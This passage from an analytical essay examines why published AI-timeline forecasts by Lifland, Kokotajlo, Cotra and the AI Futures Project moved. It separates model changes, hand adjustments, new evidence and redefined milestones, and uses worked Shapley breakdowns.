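Readers also can't rely on the figures to work out the forecast after rejecting one item. Subtracting an item gives the right answer only if it measures the effect of removing that change from the finished model. For example, someone who thinks the new model is wrong to include experiment compute might subtract a year and expect a superhuman coder in December 2030. If the project measured that item earlier in a sequence, the correct date could be different, and finding it would take one more run of the new model with α set to zero and the rest refitted.

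## Shifts from judgement, shared evidence or a changed question

Switches and mixed runs can only divide the difference between two model outputs, and many published medians aren't model outputs. Forecasters often run a model, look at the date it gives, and then move that date to allow for things the model leaves out. The shift that readers see is then

headline shift = shift in the model's median + change in the hand adjustment

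Mixed runs cannot divide the second term. Forecasters also sometimes change the milestone, statistic or conditions of a forecast, so the headline date can move even if their views have not.

### Hand adjustments

In December 2025 the AI Futures Model, run with Lifland's inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032. In the AI Futures Project blog post that introduced the model, he said he added the year and a half mainly because the model probably has flaws that nobody has found yet and because a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model assumes. He didn't say how much of the delay came from each reason.

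He had made a similar adjustment before. In April 2025 one of his models gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030, which he later thought looked closer to the truth. Both adjustments were about a year and a half, so nearly all of the two-year change in his published date matches the change between the two models. But he wanted a smaller allowance for unknown flaws in the new model because the team had tested it better, so the possible data shortage probably accounts for more of the second adjustment than of the first.

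An adjustment that looks constant can still contribute to a shift if it is a percentage rather than a fixed number of years. In December 2025 the model's date was about 5 years away and Lifland's was about 6.5. Suppose the model's next edition gives a date 3 years away. If he adds 1.5 years again, his forecast is 4.5 years away, and the model accounts for the whole 2-year shift. If he instead adds 30%, his forecast is 3.9 years away, and the smaller adjustment accounts for 0.6 years of the 2.6-year shift.

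The direction of an adjustment can also depend on the milestone. AI Futures Project reported in January 2026 that Lifland's median for the automation of coding was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work was 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model's forecast of progress after the first milestone was too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

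Some adjustments follow rules precise enough to include in a breakdown. In the August 2026 update from AI Futures Project, Halstead corrected the same omission by capping the time between the two milestones in each run, with the cap drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no cap. An analyst could switch that rule on and off in every mixed run, like any other change to the model. Halstead also cut the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, because the model seemed overconfident. That cut follows no rule, so an analyst can only report it as a separate item of 10 percentage points.

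Kokotajlo's adjustment in August was unusual because he gave both its size and its cause. He moved his date one month earlier to account for how closely events were following the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, sooner than his model predicted.

Forecasters may not know why their judgement moved. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 and said the main reason was Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He added that he probably found the argument convincing because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and by January 2026 he had forgotten why.

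### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 revision is the best-known case of a forecaster explaining a shift with a list of reasons. Two years after her report she moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, and raised the chance of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She gave seven reasons for expecting it sooner, in rough order of importance:

1. A lower bar for what counts as transformative, since AI that automates AI research might be enough.
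2. Less need for AI that learns new skills efficiently, which makes cheaper training on short tasks more plausible.
3. More weight on the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would suffice.
4. Investment and automation that speed up research as AI improves.
5. Two more years in which deep learning kept scaling.
6. Faster progress on some benchmarks than forecasters had predicted.
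7. A correction to the price of computation in 2020.

She also listed some weaker reasons for expecting it later. She did not give a size in years for any of the seven, and only the price correction has a number that an analyst could convert. Cotra decided that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, and she expected that amount to double every 2.5 years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about eight years. But spending was growing and algorithms were improving too. If effective compute grew 3.6× a year, the rate that Scott Alexander attributes to her forecast, the correction would be worth only 1.7 years. Growth in her model probably slowed in later decades, so the effect on a date near 2050 should lie between those figures. The price correction, the least important reason on her list, could therefore account for anything from a sixth to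 most of the ten-year shift.

The other reasons don't each correspond to a single input. The lower bar reduced her estimates of both the required model size and the length of the tasks the model would have to train on, and the second reason also affected task length. An analyst with her old and new spreadsheets could measure the effect of each input, but couldn't tell how much of the change in task length came from each reason.

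Cotra described her probabilities as volatile and said that, while writing the original report, she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. This variation resembles simulation noise, but more random draws don't reduce it. Part of a shift between two judgements made two years apart may be this day-to-day variation.

She also acknowledged pressures on her judgement. Over those two years, people often criticised her timelines for being too long and almost never for being too short, and most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon. She also saw a pull in the other direction, because a large revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable. A writer on Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra attributed her updates largely to thinking and talking more, and suggests that social pressure may have influenced her forecasts without any intent to deceive. A mixed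 run can't test for this, because the pressure would have acted through every input she chose.

### Crediting evidence or crediting inputs

The April 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It gives four reasons but no breakdown of how much each contributed to either shift. Two are new evidence: METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements and evaluated new models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The other two are input revisions. Both forecasters shortened their estimate of the time horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

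The four can't be four separate contributions, because the evidence affects the date only through the inputs:

| Evidence | Doubling time | Required horizon (Kokotajlo) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's new version of its measurements | Shorter | No change |
| Results for newly evaluated models | Shorter | No change |
| Further analysis of older results | Shorter | No change |
| Impressiveness of Opus 4.6 | No change | Lower |

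Opus 4.6 appears in two rows because it was one of the newly evaluated models. An analyst who attributes the shift to inputs would split the model's influence between the doubling time and the requirement, while one who attributes it to evidence would group both effects under Opus 4.6.

A small calculation shows how the two breakdowns differ. Assume that AI can now complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time, that the horizon grows exponentially, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. These are the months until the horizon reaches the requirement:

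| Doubling time | Three-year requirement | One-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69.0 | 60.3 |
| 4.75 months | 59.6 | 52.1 |
| 4 months | 50.2 | 43.9 |

Kokotajlo's two revisions bring the date forward by about 25 months, from 69.0 months away to 43.9. The Shapley values are 17.6 months for the doubling time and 7.5 for the requirement.

To credit the change to pieces of evidence, the analyst has to know what Kokotajlo would have believed without some of them. Suppose the new models account for half of the cut in the doubling time and all of the cut in the requirement, while METR's new version and the further analysis account for the other half of the doubling-time cut. The missing runs are in the middle row. The date is 52.1 months away with only the new models and 59.6 with only the other evidence. The Shapley values are now 16.3 months for the new models and 8.8 for the other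 evidence.

Both breakdowns are correct, but different readers need them. Someone who thinks a one-year horizon is too short for automated coding needs the credits for inputs or, better still, the run with the old requirement. Someone who suspects that METR's tests overstate the abilities of the newest models needs the credits for evidence.

Removing the effect of a piece of evidence is harder than reverting an input. An analyst could refit the time-horizon trend without the new models to see how much they shortened the doubling time. But no formula links the impressiveness of Opus 4.6 to a one-year requirement, so only Kokotajlo could say what he would have chosen if he had never seen it, and he would have to set aside what he now knows.

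The revision to the doubling time also came partly from new measurements and partly from a change in how much weight Kokotajlo gave to measurements he already had. In December 2025 he had already noted that the recent trend had a doubling time of about four months, but he thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same pace. By April the fast trend had continued, and he adopted four months as his median.

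Some of the evidence in the April update didn't correspond to any input, because the model at that time based its requirement on time horizons alone. The revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion a year, events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and researchers at AI companies still said that automated research was coming soon. This evidence could have affected the forecasters' choice of inputs, changed a hand adjustment or made them more comfortable with the result, and the update doesn't distinguish these effects.

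Lifland's shift raises the same question. He didn't lower the required horizon, and he shortened the doubling time by less than Kokotajlo did, yet his median moved at least as far. A shorter doubling time removes more years from a longer forecast, but scaling his roughly six remaining years by 4.5/5.5 would remove only about 1.1 years, and his median moved by about 1.5 to 2. The model's feedback from AI to research or a smaller hand adjustment might explain the rest. His starting point is also unclear, because he gave mid-2032 in December but the April update puts it at early 2032.

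The same evidence can also affect forecasters differently. Before the August update, an unpublished evaluation of research taste suggested that AI was improving at choosing and interpreting experiments faster than Lifland had thought, so he raised two inputs. Halstead's first estimates of those inputs also drew on the evaluation. Kokotajlo changed neither, because his estimate of the rate of improvement was already higher than theirs. A breakdown by inputs would attribute some of the change in Lifland's forecast to the evaluation and none of the change in Kokotajlo's, although both had taken it into account.

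### Kokotajlo's missing fourth run

Sometimes the forecasters report most of the runs that a breakdown needs. Kokotajlo's original forecast from December 2025 and his two exponential runs fill three of the four cells in this table:

| Trend | Doubling time of 5.5 months | Doubling time of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2029 | Not reported |
| Exponential | 2034 | 2030 |

Switching to the exponential trend adds 5 years (down the first column), and the faster doubling then removes 4 (across the bottom row). This is sequential substitution in one order. The other order starts with the faster doubling on a superexponential trend, but he left out that run.

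The other three runs show that the two inputs interact, because faster doubling must save much less than four years on a superexponential trend. If it saved four years on either trend, the missing run would give 2025, the year in which he published the others.

His April forecast, with four-month doublings and the lower requirement, had a median of mid-2028. Restoring the old requirement would make the date later, so the missing run's median probably falls between mid-2028 and late 2029, provided the other changes in April had little effect. If it came one year before his original date, the faster doubling would move the median 1 year earlier on the superexponential trend and 4 years earlier on the exponential one, for a Shapley value of −2.5 years. The exponential trend would account for +3.5 years instead of the +5 that the reported order suggests.

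The interaction arises partly because later doublings on a superexponential trend are already short, so a faster start saves less time. It also arises because compute and human labour grow more slowly in later years, a slowdown Lifland mentioned in the comments on AI Futures Project's post. On an exponential trend with a 5.5-month doubling time, the forecast date was eight or nine years away. Shortening that wait in proportion to the doubling time would bring the date to about 2032, but the model gave 2030, perhaps because the earlier date avoids some of the slow years.

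Anyone can in principle run the fourth case on the model's website, which has settings for the present doubling time and for how much easier each doubling gets. Lifland used both settings to test their effects separately. But the August update changed the code and the default method, so before trusting a fourth date, the user should select the time-horizon method, enter Kokotajlo's December inputs and check that the model reproduces the three reported dates.

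### Comparing answers to different questions

The Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported a delay by comparing the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's median-input date. They also mixed up the forecasters. AI Futures Project complained that they had presented the website's default date as Kokotajlo's view, when the site was using Lifland's inputs.

One reader of the December post described the shift as 2027 to 2031. Kokotajlo replied that for him it was "more like from 2027 to 2029", and elsewhere in the same comments he gave 2028 as his median when *AI 2027* came out. The project's records allow a comparison of each forecaster's median with his own earlier one:

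| Forecaster | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Median for AGI, January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

Lifland counts a bare year as its midpoint, so either shift could be off by about half a year.

A new definition of the milestone has a similar effect. Cotra's most important reason for shortening her timeline in 2022 was that she had been picturing AI that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, and now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough. She gave the example of a field that needs ten years to build an AI scientist, but would need only one if it suddenly had AI developers that made it ten times faster. Her reason combines a claim about the world, that automated AI research would quickly lead to everything else, with a choice about which event to forecast.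 The cleanest way to separate the two is to run the old model with the new milestone first, then break down only the shift that remains.

The August 2026 update changed the forecast's dates to apply to a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government slowdown. The project explained that its supplementary materials had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, but that in practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about it and some had assumed there would be none. The clarification moved the date earlier for any forecaster who had allowed for slowdowns, without any new belief about AI, and changed nothing for those who had already assumed none.

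Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a slowdown AI would be equally likely to arrive at any time from 2027 to 2037, so the median is 2032. Now add a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays arrival by ten years. Before 2037, AI can then arrive only if there is no slowdown, so the cumulative probability of arrival rises by 8 percentage points a year instead of 10. It reaches 50% after 6.25 years, which puts the median at about 2033.25. Changing the question to assume no slowdown therefore makes the median 1.25 years earlier.

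The same update changed how the model sets the effective compute that automated coding requires. The model previously extrapolated time horizons, and the update added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on the revenue of AI companies. Each forecaster gives the three methods weights, with the most on the programmer speed-up, and the model mixes their results. Because the weights must sum to one, a forecaster can't revise one without changing another, so an analyst should treat the set of weights as a single input.

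With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave nearly the same date. If each method gives a 50% chance of arrival by that date, any mixture of them does too, so the weights have almost no effect on the median. Adding the new methods therefore can't explain much of a shift in his forecast unless the time-horizon method had itself moved. The agreement made him slightly more confident. It is weaker support than agreement among three separate models would be, because all three methods use the same simulation of compute growth and AI research and differ only in how they set the requirement. He also chose the inputs for all three.

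A small overall change can also result from larger changes that partly cancel. The project described its timelines as slightly shorter than in April, even though it had replaced an old approximation that made its forecast for automated coding too early. That correction alone would have made the dates later, so other changes must have more than offset it. The update doesn't give the size of the correction or of the other changes.

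### Choosing inputs with the result in view

Every breakdown assumes that the forecasters chose the inputs and the model then produced the date. If a forecaster instead starts with a date and adjusts the inputs until the model produces it, the credits show only which inputs the forecaster found easiest to change.

The invented model makes this easy to see. Its revised inputs, in the first row below, put arrival 10 years away instead of 20. A forecaster who wanted 10 years could equally have cut D from 12 to 10.5 and raised growth from 0.6 to 1.05:

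| New inputs | Years to arrival | Shapley credit to D | Shapley credit to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 9, growth = 0.9 | 10 | −4.17 | −5.83 |
| D = 10.5, growth = 1.05 | 10 | −1.96 | −8.04 |

The old and new dates are the same in both rows, but the credit to D falls by more than half. A forecasting model with more parameters can be adjusted to reach a chosen date in many more ways. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. According to a summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the date for automated coding is especially sensitive to three of them: the shape of the time-horizon trend, its current doubling time and the horizon required. The April update revised two of the three.

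In August, AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose inputs, though they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland was an exception, as he looked at the output of the simplified speed-up model before setting his inputs for that method. Kokotajlo said that he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied. But the simplified model has only three inputs and a few lines of arithmetic, so an experienced forecaster could probably estimate roughly what date a guess would produce.

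*AI 2027* linked the expected date and the model more directly. Kokotajlo later recalled that the team first set the scenario's date from his own median, which rested partly on a crude version of the gaps model. He said they then spent months developing and editing the scenario and the supporting forecasts together. Because the date and the model influenced each other, a breakdown of the model's inputs can't fully explain why the scenario was set in 2027.

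Forecasters can limit the problem by recording each input and the reason for it before running the model, and by publishing the first result along with any later changes. An analyst could then treat the original and retuned inputs as separate editions and show how far the retuning alone moved the median.
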